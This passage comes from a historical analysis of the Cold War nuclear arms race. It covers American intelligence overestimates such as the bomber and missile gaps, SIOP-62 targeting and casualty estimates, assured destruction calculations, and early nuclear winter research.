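Several witnesses admitted that Moscow had wanted to be ahead. Tsygichko said that the political leaders set out to gain superiority after reaching parity in the early 1970s, and that parity became official policy only after 1985. Danilevich said the Soviet Union had sought superiority "just as the U.S." did. Hines believes the Soviets wanted superiority for safety and to protect their influence abroad, and that informed officers did not think it would let them win a nuclear war.

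The historian Sergey Radchenko puts more weight on prestige. In *To Run the World* (2024), which draws on Soviet archives, he argues that Soviet leaders wanted recognition as a great power, above all from the United States, while also claiming to lead a world revolution. Their need for American approval conflicted with their wish to defeat America. This helps explain why Khrushchev boasted about missiles he did not have, and why Brezhnev valued agreements that treated the two countries as equals.

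Prestige best explains what foreigners could see, such as missile tests and the number of launchers. It does not explain why factories filled warehouses with surplus missiles, or why Moscow spent so much on protecting electronics. The needs of industry explain the surplus, and fear better explains the spending on protection. The desire to be ahead helps explain why the build-up continued after the Soviet Union had caught up, although people who regarded every balance as temporary could also have wanted a lead out of fear.

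Hines thought that if the United States had cut back, the Soviet Union would probably have gone on building, because its leaders wanted superiority and its factories needed orders. This was his own judgement, and he had seen no Soviet document that could settle the question. He also had evidence that Soviet designers copied American advances, so an American decision to hold back a new technology such as MIRVs might have influenced Moscow more than a decision to build fewer missiles.

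## Intelligence estimates compared with what was later found

American officials could respond only to the forces they thought the enemy had, and several times between 1942 and 1985 they believed in forces that did not exist. In one popular version of the action-reaction theory, this drove the arms race because Washington always overestimated its rival, built weapons to counter the inflated estimate, and so gave Moscow something real to fear. Historians can now check that claim in five cases, one involving Germany and four involving the Soviet Union.

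### The German bomb

In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the atomic laboratory at the University of Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be "dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before American bombs would be ready. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, notes that Compton had no access to intelligence on the German project. He assumed that German physicists were as capable as his colleagues, and his warning also helped his case for speeding up the American work.

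Compton overestimated the German project. His assumption was fair, since the two countries had been at about the same stage. But that summer the Americans moved from research to production, while the Germans decided that they could not afford a bomb and that nobody else was likely to succeed in building one either.

By the end of 1943 British intelligence, which had a spy at a German scientific publisher, had concluded that the German atomic bomb project was making no real progress. The British could follow the physicist Werner Heisenberg's movements too easily for a secret weapons project, and they saw no sign of the industry a bomb would require. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, replied in January 1944 that this evidence was "indirect and negative" and that he could not accept it as final while any real possibility of a German bomb remained. In November 1944 Samuel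 Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that searched captured laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. He later told the Senate, according to TIME, that top German physicists had thought such weapons "a hundred years away".

By then, fear of a German bomb had led the United States to build the factories for its own. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told members of Congress that the country was probably in a race with Germany. In June he told some of them that it *had been* in one. The work did not slow down, and in 1945 the United States used the bombs on Japan, which had none. Wellerstein identifies only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, who left Los Alamos once the race with Germany was clearly over.

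### The bomber gap

At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 new Soviet Bison jet bombers flying past in three groups. US Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the Soviet air force probably had only ten, which circled and flew past again in different formations, though nobody has ever confirmed this story.

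In March 1956 American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would have 400 Bisons and 300 of the slower, propeller-driven Bears in service by mid-1959. Soviet factories built fewer than 100 Bisons in all, and the long-range air force kept about 100 Bears. A 1954 estimate, made before the air show, had come much closer by forecasting about 100 jet heavy bombers.

*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, reprints a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan on how the air force estimated Soviet bomber production. Its analysts worked out the floor space of the Bison factory from German wartime photographs, then assumed that the factory ran two shifts, would keep getting more efficient and would soon be joined by a second one. They also thought that Moscow wanted to destroy a long list of American targets, which would take about 500 bombers. This belief made the high production figures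 look right.

A group of CIA economists under Edward Proctor studied the tail numbers of Soviet Bison bombers. These ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The economists concluded that the factory was building Bisons in batches of five, not ten as the air force had assumed, and that output was therefore about half the official estimate. In July 1956 the new U-2 spy plane photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases, and the pictures showed no Bisons at any of them.

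After the air show, the campaign to build more American bombers "went into high gear" (Arms Control Wonk, 2012), and Congress gave the air force more money than President Eisenhower had requested. Boeing eventually built 744 B-52s, but the air force would have wanted a large fleet anyway, so the bomber gap can explain only some of them.

An error in the opposite direction shaped the air defence of North America, another large programme of the 1950s. Wohlstetter points out that the studies behind it assumed that Soviet ICBMs would not be a threat until the late 1960s and that hydrogen bombs would matter little. The United States therefore spent heavily on defences against bombers while the Soviet Union was turning to missiles, which those defences could not stop.

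### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. In November American intelligence forecast 500 Soviet ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if the Soviets rushed. Kaplan found no solid evidence behind this number. In his account, air force analysts had expected 500 bombers, and when the bombers failed to appear, they reused the number for missiles.

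Bird and Bird also include a formerly secret CIA history by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, which compares the forecasts approved in February 1960 with what the Soviet Union had in place.

| Date | Actual Soviet ICBM launchers | Forecast by most agencies | Forecast by the air force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
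| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The midpoint of the main forecast of Soviet missiles for mid-1961 was more than 40 times too high. In August 1960, the agencies attached 36 dissenting footnotes to a single estimate. For mid-1963, the air force expected 700 missiles and the CIA 400, while the army and navy, which competed with the air force for money, expected 200. Each service's forecast suited its budget interests, much as Huntington would have predicted, but even the lowest was more than twice the real figure.

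The main technical mistake concerned the SS-6, the large and awkward first Soviet ICBM. Its supercooled fuel could not stay in the missile for long, but Soviet engineers kept testing it, so American analysts expected the Soviet Union to deploy it widely. The analysts did not know that Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few and wait for a better missile.

Some evidence suggested that the forecasts were too high. By August 1959 American monitors had recorded only 25 Soviet ICBM tests, although a panel of experts had expected 30 to 40. Another group examined about 95 places where the Soviet Union might have been putting missiles and could confirm only the test range. One CIA analyst calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to half a million construction workers, which would be hard to hide. The air force replied, correctly, that the U-2 had not yet flown over most of the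 country, and nobody could rule out missiles in the areas it had missed.

American secrecy made the problem worse. Eisenhower had good reason to doubt the missile gap, but he would not say so in public for fear of exposing the U-2 flights. This let Democrats, including Kennedy, keep campaigning on it.

Satellite photographs and a spy's reports settled the question. In August 1960 the first successful Corona satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The following spring Oleg Penkovskiy, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, told CIA and British officers that Khrushchev was bluffing and that the ICBM force barely existed. In September 1961 American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers and said the number would not grow much in the next few months.

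Alarm at the Soviet successes of 1957 had already led Washington to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, according to Bird and Bird. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, and blames the shock of the Soviet missile tests and satellites. The agency was defending its own record, but the timing supports its argument, because Sputnik had frightened the public before the November forecast appeared. The estimates were also less alarming about Soviet intentions than the political debate was. In August 1958, American intelligence still judged that Moscow did not intend to start a general war, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*.

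Kennedy kept adding Minuteman missiles after the supposed missile gap had been disproved. In 1967 President Johnson told a private gathering that satellite photographs had shown American guesses to be far off, and that "We were building things we didn't need to build." He said the United States now knew how many missiles the enemy had. He was right about the current number, but American officials, who had earlier guessed too high, were now underestimating how many missiles the Soviets would have in the future.

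### The 1960s: forecasts that were too low

Wohlstetter checked 51 predictions about Soviet missiles and bombers that two Secretaries of Defense had made in their annual reports to Congress. All of them went beyond what American intelligence could already see in place or under construction. If the predictions had been unbiased, the actual Soviet figure should have been above the middle of the Secretary's range about half the time. It was above the middle in 49 of the 51 cases, and above the top of the range in 42.

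The errors were also large. On average, the Soviet force grew by at least twice as much as the Secretary had predicted. For example, if a Secretary could see 300 missiles and predicted 400, an error of that size would mean the Soviet Union ended up with 500 or more.

This disproves the claim that Americans always overestimated the Soviet Union, though the count is weaker evidence than it looks. The 51 predictions were not independent, because a Secretary who misjudged Soviet plans one year would probably repeat the mistake the next. They were also statements to Congress, not the intelligence agencies' own forecasts, and a Secretary trying to hold down spending had a reason to prefer low numbers.

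The low forecasts probably made it easier for Washington to stop at 1,000 Minuteman missiles while the Soviet force was catching up. Wohlstetter thinks a government's response to a threat depends on what the response would cost and what else it wants to do with the money, and he does not say that better forecasts would have led to more missiles. His best example is McNamara, who gave the expected growth of the Soviet missile force as his reason for *not* building a full missile defence for American cities.

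During the same years, American officials worried too little about Soviet missiles and too much about Soviet defences such as the Tallinn network. Their worry about the defences helped them justify MIRVs.

Wohlstetter's argument still has followers. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, presented its study of the arms race as an update of his work and complained that critics "virtually always" blame American weapons for provoking other countries. Wohlstetter's count is good evidence against the claim that American overestimates drove the whole race, but it reveals little about whether Moscow was responding to American weapons, because it measures only what Americans expected.

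### Team B and the "window of vulnerability"

Wohlstetter's articles fuelled a national argument about nuclear policy, according to *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*, and conservatives began attacking the CIA's yearly assessments of the Soviet threat. In 1976 the government gave a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, the same secret information as the CIA and asked for an independent assessment. The panel, chaired by the historian Richard Pipes, concluded that Soviet missiles were more accurate than the CIA thought and that Moscow was seeking the ability to win a nuclear war. Podvig shows that both ideas influenced the official estimates that followed, one of which said that the Soviet goal was to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war".

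By the end of the decade many American officials believed that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90 percent of American ICBMs with as few as 210 of its own. New American missiles would not be ready until the mid to late 1980s. The years in between became known as the "window of vulnerability".

The danger depended mostly on accuracy. Since half of all warheads land within one CEP of the target, a warhead that can destroy a silo from exactly that distance has a 50 percent chance of success. For other distances, assuming that the misses scatter evenly around the target in a bell curve, the formula is:

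Chance of destroying the silo = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / CEP)²)

The lethal radius is the greatest distance at which the explosion would destroy the silo. It depends on the warhead's yield and the strength of the silo. Accuracy matters a great deal because the ratio of the lethal radius to the CEP is squared. The chance of destroying the silo is 50 percent when the two are equal and 94 percent when the lethal radius is twice the CEP.

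American intelligence estimated that the newest Soviet missiles of the late 1970s had a CEP of about 220 to 280 metres. The Soviet military, using its own flight tests, put it at 350 to 400 metres. The table applies the formula to both ranges, assuming an illustrative lethal radius of 300 metres, perfectly reliable missiles and an attack on 1,000 silos.

| CEP | Source | One warhead per silo | Two warheads per silo | Silos surviving two warheads each |
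|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 m | American estimate | 72% | 92% | about 75 |
| 280 m | American estimate | 55% | 80% | about 205 |
| 350 m | Soviet tests | 40% | 64% | about 360 |
| 400 m | Soviet tests | 32% | 54% | about 460 |

With a CEP of 220 metres, the attack leaves about 75 missiles in their silos. At 400 metres, it leaves about 460, not counting American submarines and bombers. Missiles also sometimes fail. If only 85 percent work, the chance of destroying a silo with two warheads falls from 92 to 85 percent at 220 metres, and from 54 to 47 percent at 400 metres.

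Podvig did a fuller calculation with the real yields and numbers of Soviet missiles. In 1981 American intelligence said that a Soviet attack with two warheads per silo could already destroy 75 to 80 percent of the Minuteman force. According to Podvig, the Soviet Union barely reached that level in 1991. When he put the American figures for accuracy and yield into his model, he got the American results, so the disagreement came from those figures, not his method.

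The mistake came from a reasonable inference. In 1974 American intelligence predicted that the next generation of Soviet missiles, due in the early 1980s, might reach a CEP of 280 metres. When the Soviet Union began testing improved missiles in October 1977, analysts apparently thought this generation had arrived early, but these were upgrades of existing missiles. Soviet missiles with a CEP of 220 metres did not enter service until 1988. American intelligence corrected part of the error in 1985 by raising its estimate of the SS-19's CEP from about 220 metres to about 390.

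Even the CIA's original estimate overstated the accuracy of Soviet missiles. In 1974 the agency thought the first Soviet MIRVed missiles had a CEP of about 470 metres, but Soviet papers give 650 to 700. Team B made the error larger by moving the official figure to about 400.

The Soviet accuracy figures come from test flights of about 6,300 kilometres, but a real attack would have required flights of 8,000 to 9,000. Accuracy usually gets worse with distance, so the missiles would probably have been less accurate in a war than in the tests, which would put the American estimate even further from the truth.

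Americans also overestimated the strength of Soviet silos. They thought some could withstand 5,000 pounds per square inch of blast pressure, or even 15,000 to 25,000. The strongest Soviet silos were built for 1,500, and in 1985 fewer than a third met that standard. This error inflated estimates of the forces the Soviet Union would have left after a nuclear exchange, which worried Nitze. In 1978 American intelligence predicted that in ten years, an attack with two warheads per silo would leave the Soviet Union with about 670 ICBMs, while a similar attack on the United States would leave it with no more than 17.

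Forecasts of Soviet warhead numbers were also mostly too high. In 1974 the highest forecast was 14,000 warheads on ICBMs by the mid-1980s, and in 1981–82 American intelligence expected about 10,000 by 1988. The missile totals in the Soviet papers that Podvig published work out to about 6,300 warheads for that year. American intelligence had reached the 10,000 figure by assuming that Moscow would ignore the SALT II treaty's limits, but Podvig thinks that internal Soviet plans held the number down at least as much as the treaty did.

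The supposed window of vulnerability helped win support for the MX missile, the Trident II submarine missile and eventually the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile shield, although work on the MX had begun before Team B met. In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft concluded that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible, but it still recommended building the MX and putting it in existing Minuteman silos. This made little sense as a way to reduce vulnerability, because a missile with ten warheads is a more valuable target than a Minuteman with three, and the silos were no harder to hit.

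### What satellites could not photograph

After 1961 the United States never again made a mistake about existing Soviet missiles on the scale of the missile gap. A silo takes many months to build and is easy to see from above, so analysts could count silos and watch new ones appear, but this helped only with forecasts a year or two ahead. Wohlstetter's 51 predictions were about weapons that nobody had started to install, and satellite photographs could not show what Soviet leaders had decided to build.

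The accuracy of Soviet missiles was harder to judge than their number. Analysts could track test flights and intercept the missiles' radio signals, but they had to infer from these how close the warheads would land to their targets, and they had no Soviet test reports to check their answers against. In 1979 official reviewers faulted earlier estimates for missing how fast Soviet accuracy was improving, but the newer estimates they used for comparison were also wrong.

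Soviet intentions were even harder to estimate, and analysts usually inferred them from the size of the build-up. But the fact that it didn't slow down after parity could mean that Soviet leaders wanted to win a nuclear war, that they feared falling behind again, or that nobody had the power to stop missile production. Photographs of missile silos could not show which explanation was correct.

Soviet secrecy led American intelligence to overestimate Soviet forces at some times and underestimate them at others. In the 1950s it hid how few bombers and missiles the country had, which suited Khrushchev, and in the 1960s it hid how many more were coming. A government that is weaker than its rival believes can rarely prove it safely. By the late 1970s, for example, Moscow might have calmed American fears by publishing its missile test results, but this would have shown the United States how often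 its missiles missed.

Better intelligence was rarely enough to stop a weapons programme that mistaken fears had started or sped up. American bomb work continued after Goudsmit found no German bomb, the Minuteman force kept growing after the missile gap was found not to exist, and the United States put the MX in silos after the Scowcroft commission had dismissed the threat it was meant to answer. By the time better information arrived, each programme had money, staff and new justifications.

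## War plans and the damage they would have done

In September 1961, the month American intelligence abandoned its belief in a missile gap, President Kennedy heard how the United States would fight a nuclear war. The briefing, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), described an attack with up to 3,267 weapons on the Soviet Union, China and their allies. The government has never released a complete SIOP, but briefings, internal complaints and official histories show why the planners included so many weapons and what they expected the weapons to do.

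### How the target list grew

In the late 1950s the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the air force's long-range bombers and missiles, planned its own nuclear attacks. So did the American commanders in Europe, the Atlantic and the Pacific. SAC had about half the scheduled targets and the other commands had the rest. But two commanders often aimed at the same place, and conferences to sort out the overlap failed.

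David Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) is the classic history of this period. As the National Security Archive summarises it, intelligence officers kept finding new targets, and SAC used the growing list to ask for more weapons. The army and navy doubted that such massive attacks were needed but could not restrain a more powerful rival.

President Eisenhower had doubts too. In November 1958 he heard a briefing on a study that assigned a weapon to every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people, and he objected that there was "a human limit" to the devastation people could endure. He ordered a comparison of attacks on military targets alone with attacks on an "optimum mix" of military and urban-industrial targets. The comparison found that only the mix would let the United States "prevail". His science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, noted that prevailing in this sense meant killing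 more than a third of the Soviet population. Eisenhower approved the mix anyway in February 1960, and that August General Thomas Power of SAC took charge of a joint staff to write a single plan.

Power's staff started with more than 80,000 potential targets and cut them to 3,729 installations. One explosion can destroy several neighbouring installations, so the planners grouped them around aim points called designated ground zeros. The first SIOP had 1,043 ground zeros, including 706 in the Soviet Union, and the total had risen to 1,060 by the time of Kennedy's briefing. The single list removed accidental duplication between commands, but planners still deliberately assigned an average of three weapons to each ground zero.

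### Why one target needed several weapons

Eisenhower had required at least a 75 percent chance that a weapon would reach each target. Carl Kaysen's *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a critique by a Harvard economist on the White House staff, gives the average weapon in the plan a 56.8 percent chance of arriving. If weapons fail independently of one another, the odds improve like this:

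| Weapons sent to one target | Chance that at least one arrives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56.8% |
| 2 | 81.3% |
| 3 | 91.9% |
| 4 | 96.5% |
| 5 | 98.5% |

Two average weapons are enough to meet Eisenhower's minimum. The planners at first wanted 97 percent at 202 ground zeros, which takes five weapons at each. They later kept that standard for only seven ground zeros and set 95 percent for another 215, which takes four weapons at each. The average across the whole plan was 85 percent, according to Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964).

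Herbert York, the Pentagon's director of research, told Robert McNamara in February 1961 that raising the required probability of severe damage from 90 to 99 percent would double the number of weapons needed, while lowering it to 70 percent would halve that number. This is because each extra weapon removes the same fraction of the remaining risk of failure, so reducing that risk from 10 percent to 1 percent takes as many weapons as reducing it from 100 percent to 10.

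The planners also defined damage narrowly, counting blast but not fire or radiation. They counted no damage from weapons that missed, although Admiral Arleigh Burke, the chief of naval operations, pointed out that "misses will kill a lot of Russians and Chinese". When McNamara asked how many weapons they would assign to a city like Hiroshima or Nagasaki, the answer was three 80-kiloton weapons, with a combined yield about eleven times that of the Nagasaki bomb.

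The target list was the same whether the United States struck first or retaliated, so in retaliation several weapons could fall on an airfield whose bombers had already left. General George Decker, the army chief of staff, complained that the plan reflected the forces available, and he called for more precise objectives. Admiral Roy Johnson, the planning staff's deputy director from 1962, later said that SAC's officers "never seemed to be satisfied that to kill once was enough", because overkill created a need for more forces and a larger budget (quoted in Burr 2007, *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*). Johnson was a naval officer talking about a rival service, and York's arithmetic shows how cautious standards could produce the same result without a budget motive.

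After Kistiakowsky reported on the plan in November 1960, Eisenhower told an aide that it "frighten[ed] the devil out of me". He had two months left in office, and the plan took effect the following April.

### The fallout limits

The Joint Chiefs had set limits on the radiation the attack could spread over friendly and neutral countries and Eastern Europe. Official accounts conflict on whether SIOP-62 met them. Burr and Savranskaya, summarising one declassified history, report that it exceeded the limits. According to SAC's next history, it was the following year's plan, SIOP-63, that exceeded them. That history says SIOP-62 stayed within the limits because many of its weapons would have exploded in the air, which produces less local fallout than exploding them on the ground.

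The way the staff counted fallout may explain the conflict. For SIOP-62 it calculated fallout as if only one weapon would explode at each ground zero, although the plan assigned an average of three, and it ignored fallout from Soviet weapons. For SIOP-63 the Chiefs told the staff to add up the doses. Some doses then exceeded the limits, even after the planners had reduced yields and raised the height of the explosions. SIOP-62 could therefore have met the limits as the staff calculated them but exceeded them in a war.

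### How many people would have died

In June 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Joint Chiefs gave the White House estimates of how many people a US nuclear attack would kill. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) describes their report. They expected an attack with the full force to kill 108 million people in the Soviet Union, 104 million in China and 2.6 million in Poland. They gave the Soviet deaths as 54 percent of the population, but 54 percent of their own population figure of 217 million is 117 million.

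Kaysen's paper gives the same percentages and explains how the planners calculated them. They assumed that at least one weapon would reach every ground zero and that shelter would give 60 percent protection from fallout, and they counted only deaths in the first 72 hours. They ignored possible losses at American bases, which would have reduced the attack.

Two other estimates are higher. The journalist Fred Kaplan, who read navy files on the plan, found a figure of 285 million Soviet and Chinese dead. Daniel Ellsberg obtained the other estimate while working at the Pentagon. In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he recalled that it put immediate deaths in the two countries at 275 million, rising to 325 million over six months, and total deaths at about 600 million once Eastern Europe, American allies and neutral countries were included.

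| Estimate for the full force | Deaths | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs, June 1961 | About 212–221 million | Soviet Union and China, first 72 hours |
| Kaplan, from navy files | 285 million | Soviet Union and China |
| Ellsberg's recollection | 325 million | Soviet Union and China, six months |
| Ellsberg's recollection | About 600 million | All countries, six months |

The Joint Chiefs' figures are the best documented, but their method makes them too low for the attack they describe. Ellsberg's figures cover more of the harm but depend on his memory. The planners left out fire, which lowered their estimates, and nobody had yet counted deaths from cooling and famine.

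Kaysen put American deaths at 16 million or more. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Summary of Population Fatalities from Nuclear War in 1966* (1962) forecast that a war in 1966 that began with a Soviet attack on military and urban targets would kill 75 million people in the United States, 115 million in Western Europe and 65 to 75 million in the Soviet Union. If the Soviet Union aimed only at military targets but exploded its weapons on the ground, 56 million Americans would still die.

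The SIOP would have killed a huge number of people without disarming the Soviet Union. Even if the United States struck first, the Joint Chiefs expected severe damage to only 42 percent of Soviet strategic attack forces. Kaysen sketched an alternative in which 41 bombers, flying low to avoid radar, would attack 62 ground zeros at Soviet bomber bases and missile sites. Attacks on 26 staging bases would follow an hour later. He thought the first raid would kill fewer than a million Soviet citizens, less than a hundredth of the SIOP's toll. His plan depended on complete surprise and untested assumptions, but it shows how little of the SIOP's killing served to destroy the weapons that threatened American cities.

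### Assured destruction and the flat part of the curve

McNamara asked for more options, and SIOP-63, which took effect in August 1962, had five main ones, some of which withheld attacks on cities. The plan remained enormously destructive, with about 80 weapons assigned to greater Moscow. McNamara then increasingly judged the size of the force by a simpler standard, assured destruction.

McNamara's officials set the required level of destruction at 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. In a passage quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, two of them, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, called the figures a "judgment" by McNamara that the president, Congress and apparently the public had accepted. The judgment was not a finding about what would deter Soviet leaders, and much less destruction might have deterred them.

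Enthoven and Smith published the calculations in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). The last column below follows from their figures.

| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet deaths | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed | Extra deaths per additional 100 warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 million | 15% | 59% | 37 million |
| 200 | 52 million | 21% | 72% | 15 million |
| 400 | 74 million | 30% | 76% | 11 million |
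| 800 | 96 million | 39% | 77% | 5.5 million |
| 1,200 | 109 million | 44% | 77% | 3.3 million |
| 1,600 | 116 million | 47% | 77% | 1.8 million |

The first warheads would hit the largest cities and industrial centres, leaving smaller and smaller places for the rest. Two hundred delivered warheads would meet McNamara's standard, and beyond 400 the damage to industry would hardly increase. Yet according to McNamara's *Mutual Deterrence*, the American alert forces alone carried more than 2,200 weapons in 1967, averaging more than a megaton each.

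A Pentagon paper of August 1963 used assured destruction to justify 1,200 Minuteman missiles, arguing that a larger force would add little usable power. In comments published by the State Department, an official who criticised the paper suspected that Enthoven would respond by changing "the rationale of the DOD figures without changing the figures". Assured destruction helped McNamara argue against an even larger force, but it could not explain the size of the force he had.

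### The planners' reply

Defenders of the plan had a good argument against simply dividing the number of weapons by the number of cities, because a Soviet attack would destroy some weapons on the ground, others would break down, and air defences would stop more. But even if half of the 2,200 alert weapons were lost before launch and 56.8 percent of the rest arrived, as Kaysen's figure for 1961 implies, about 625 would explode on their targets, still three times as many as assured destruction required. The Soviet Union would have had to destroy about 84 percent of the alert force before launch to bring the number below 200.

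The Joint Chiefs told Kennedy that some 800 of about 1,000 ground zeros were military. Destroying bomber bases could save American lives, but it was hard to save enough of them. Kaysen calculated that a few megatons on American cities could kill between 5 and 13 million people, because so many lived in New York and Chicago. The Chiefs expected some Soviet weapons to get through even if the United States struck first. They also said that sparing cities had "little practical meaning as a humanitarian measure", since fallout from the military targets would kill many millions anyway.

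The planners wanted thousands of weapons because they needed to hit military targets, but those weapons could neither protect the United States nor spare Soviet civilians.

### What Soviet planners expected

Soviet studies were just as bleak. In the BDM interviews, former officials described a 1968 Defence Ministry study that found the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. During an exercise in 1972, Soviet leaders heard that an American attack would kill 80 million of their citizens and destroy 85 percent of the country's industry. A general who was present recalled that Brezhnev trembled when officers asked him to push a button, and that he asked Marshal Grechko, "this is definitely an exercise?"

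The only source for this story is one man's recollection about two decades later. The forecast of 80 million deaths is still plausible, since it falls between Enthoven and Smith's results for 400 and 800 delivered warheads, though Soviet planners may have assumed a different kind of attack.

These findings did not stop the build-up, and the Soviet stockpile more than doubled during the 1970s. Official doctrine still held that the country could survive and win a nuclear war, but the interviewees said no one in the leadership believed it. Soviet models of a war in Central Europe showed that using a fifth of the nuclear weapons there would make military operations impossible. The Kremlin told the General Staff to plan for using them anyway, but the officers never produced detailed plans.

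### What the leaders would have ordered

Officers prepared these war plans, but no American or Soviet leader ever had to decide whether to carry one out. Kaysen doubted that a president would order the SIOP if Soviet troops beat three American divisions in Germany. After a briefing on the effects of nuclear war, Kennedy remarked to his Secretary of State, "And we call ourselves the human race." McNamara said years later that in a crisis he could have "cut back on the strike options" to make an attack the right size.

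The Joint Chiefs warned Kennedy in 1961 that once he gave the order, there was "no effective mechanism for rapid rework of the plan". SAC's historians thought that a nuclear attack would badly damage, and perhaps destroy, the communications needed for a more selective response. Commanders in the field, some of whom already had authority to launch in such circumstances, would then have had to improvise with their remaining weapons.

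## Climate models and the question of human extinction

When the first SIOP took effect, nobody had calculated what smoke from hundreds of burning cities would do to the weather, but officials had already wondered about extinction. Robock, Xia and Mian (2026), in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*, quote a 1958 memo in which Robert Cutler, President Eisenhower's national security assistant, told him that no one knew what a nuclear war would do to the weather or to crops, and that "it is possible that life on the planet might be extinguished". Until the mid-1970s, scientists looked mainly at fallout, dust and damage to the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light.

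### The smoke hypothesis

In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that smoke from a nuclear war could block sunlight over most of the Northern Hemisphere. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan then made the first estimate of how cold it would get. Their paper, *Nuclear winter* (1983), is usually known as TTAPS, after their initials. They predicted that many wars of several thousand megatons could reduce daylight to a few percent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C. They also suggested that even 100 megatons exploded over large city centres might keep the land below freezing for months.

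The argument is that nuclear explosions would set cities on fire, and the burning wood, oil and plastic would give off soot, or black carbon. The heat of the fires would carry the soot upward. If it rose above the clouds, rain could not wash it out, and it would absorb sunlight that would otherwise warm the ground. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, explained why hundreds of megatons of atmospheric tests had not already had this effect. The tests were spread over many years and took place over deserts, atolls and tundra, where there was little to burn.

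Sagan's group announced its results at a Washington conference almost two months before the paper appeared, and Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) was sceptical of the publicity. Edward Teller, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, called Sagan a "propagandizer". But *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) notes that Teller did not directly dispute that the climate might cool. He said there were too many uncertainties to know.

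Other critics pointed out that TTAPS had treated land and ocean separately, so its continents got no warmth from the sea. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model, found milder cooling, and concluded that a global apocalypse was very unlikely. They still expected serious damage to harvests.

The TTAPS group replied to such criticism in *Climate and Smoke* (1990), predicting that midsummer temperatures in the northern mid-latitudes would fall by 10 to 20 °C on average, and by up to 35 °C in places. They had cut some of their estimates of burnable material by half or more, but had raised their estimate of the soot produced per tonne of fuel five- or sixfold. They also now expected rain to remove 10 to 25 percent of the soot immediately, down from 25 to 50 percent. Even if these corrections offset one another, their size shows that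 the fires were poorly understood.

### From burning cities to soot

The first uncertainty is how much would burn, which depends on the targets. A warhead aimed at a missile silo may burn only grassland, while one aimed at an oil refinery could burn a large part of the nearest city. Turco and colleagues estimated that an average 400-kiloton warhead exploding in the air could start fires over as much as 300 to 500 square kilometres. They expected 25 to 75 percent of the combustible material in the warring countries' cities to burn, even if cities were hit only because of the military and industrial sites in them.

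Their figures for wood show how quickly the uncertainties multiply. They estimate that buildings in NATO and Warsaw Pact countries contain about 7,800 million tonnes of timber. The table combines this figure with the low and high ends of their ranges and a value in between.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the wood that burns | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Soot per tonne of wood burned | 0.2% | 1% | 3% |
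| Share of soot left after the first rain | 75% | 82.5% | 90% |
| Soot from wood alone | 3 million tonnes | 32 million tonnes | 158 million tonnes |

The high figure is more than 50 times the low one, mostly because the two are based on different values for the soot produced per tonne of material burned. Researchers measured this in test fires. The larger fires burned stacks of wood weighing about 100 kilograms, and a burning city may behave quite differently.

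Oil and plastics are scarcer than wood but much sootier. Burning half of the roughly 500 million tonnes in the two alliances' main oil stores would add another 8 to 25 million tonnes of soot. *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (Cheung, Kushner and colleagues, 2025) gives the 1990 range for a full-scale war as 20 to 290 million tonnes of soot from all fuels together.

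Newer research has not narrowed this range much. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) warns that past city fires may be a poor guide because building materials have changed, and that scientists do not understand well how collapsed buildings burn compared with standing ones.

### How high the smoke rises

Rain and settling clear most soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years. The same fires could therefore change the climate for a decade or hardly affect it, depending on how high their smoke rises.

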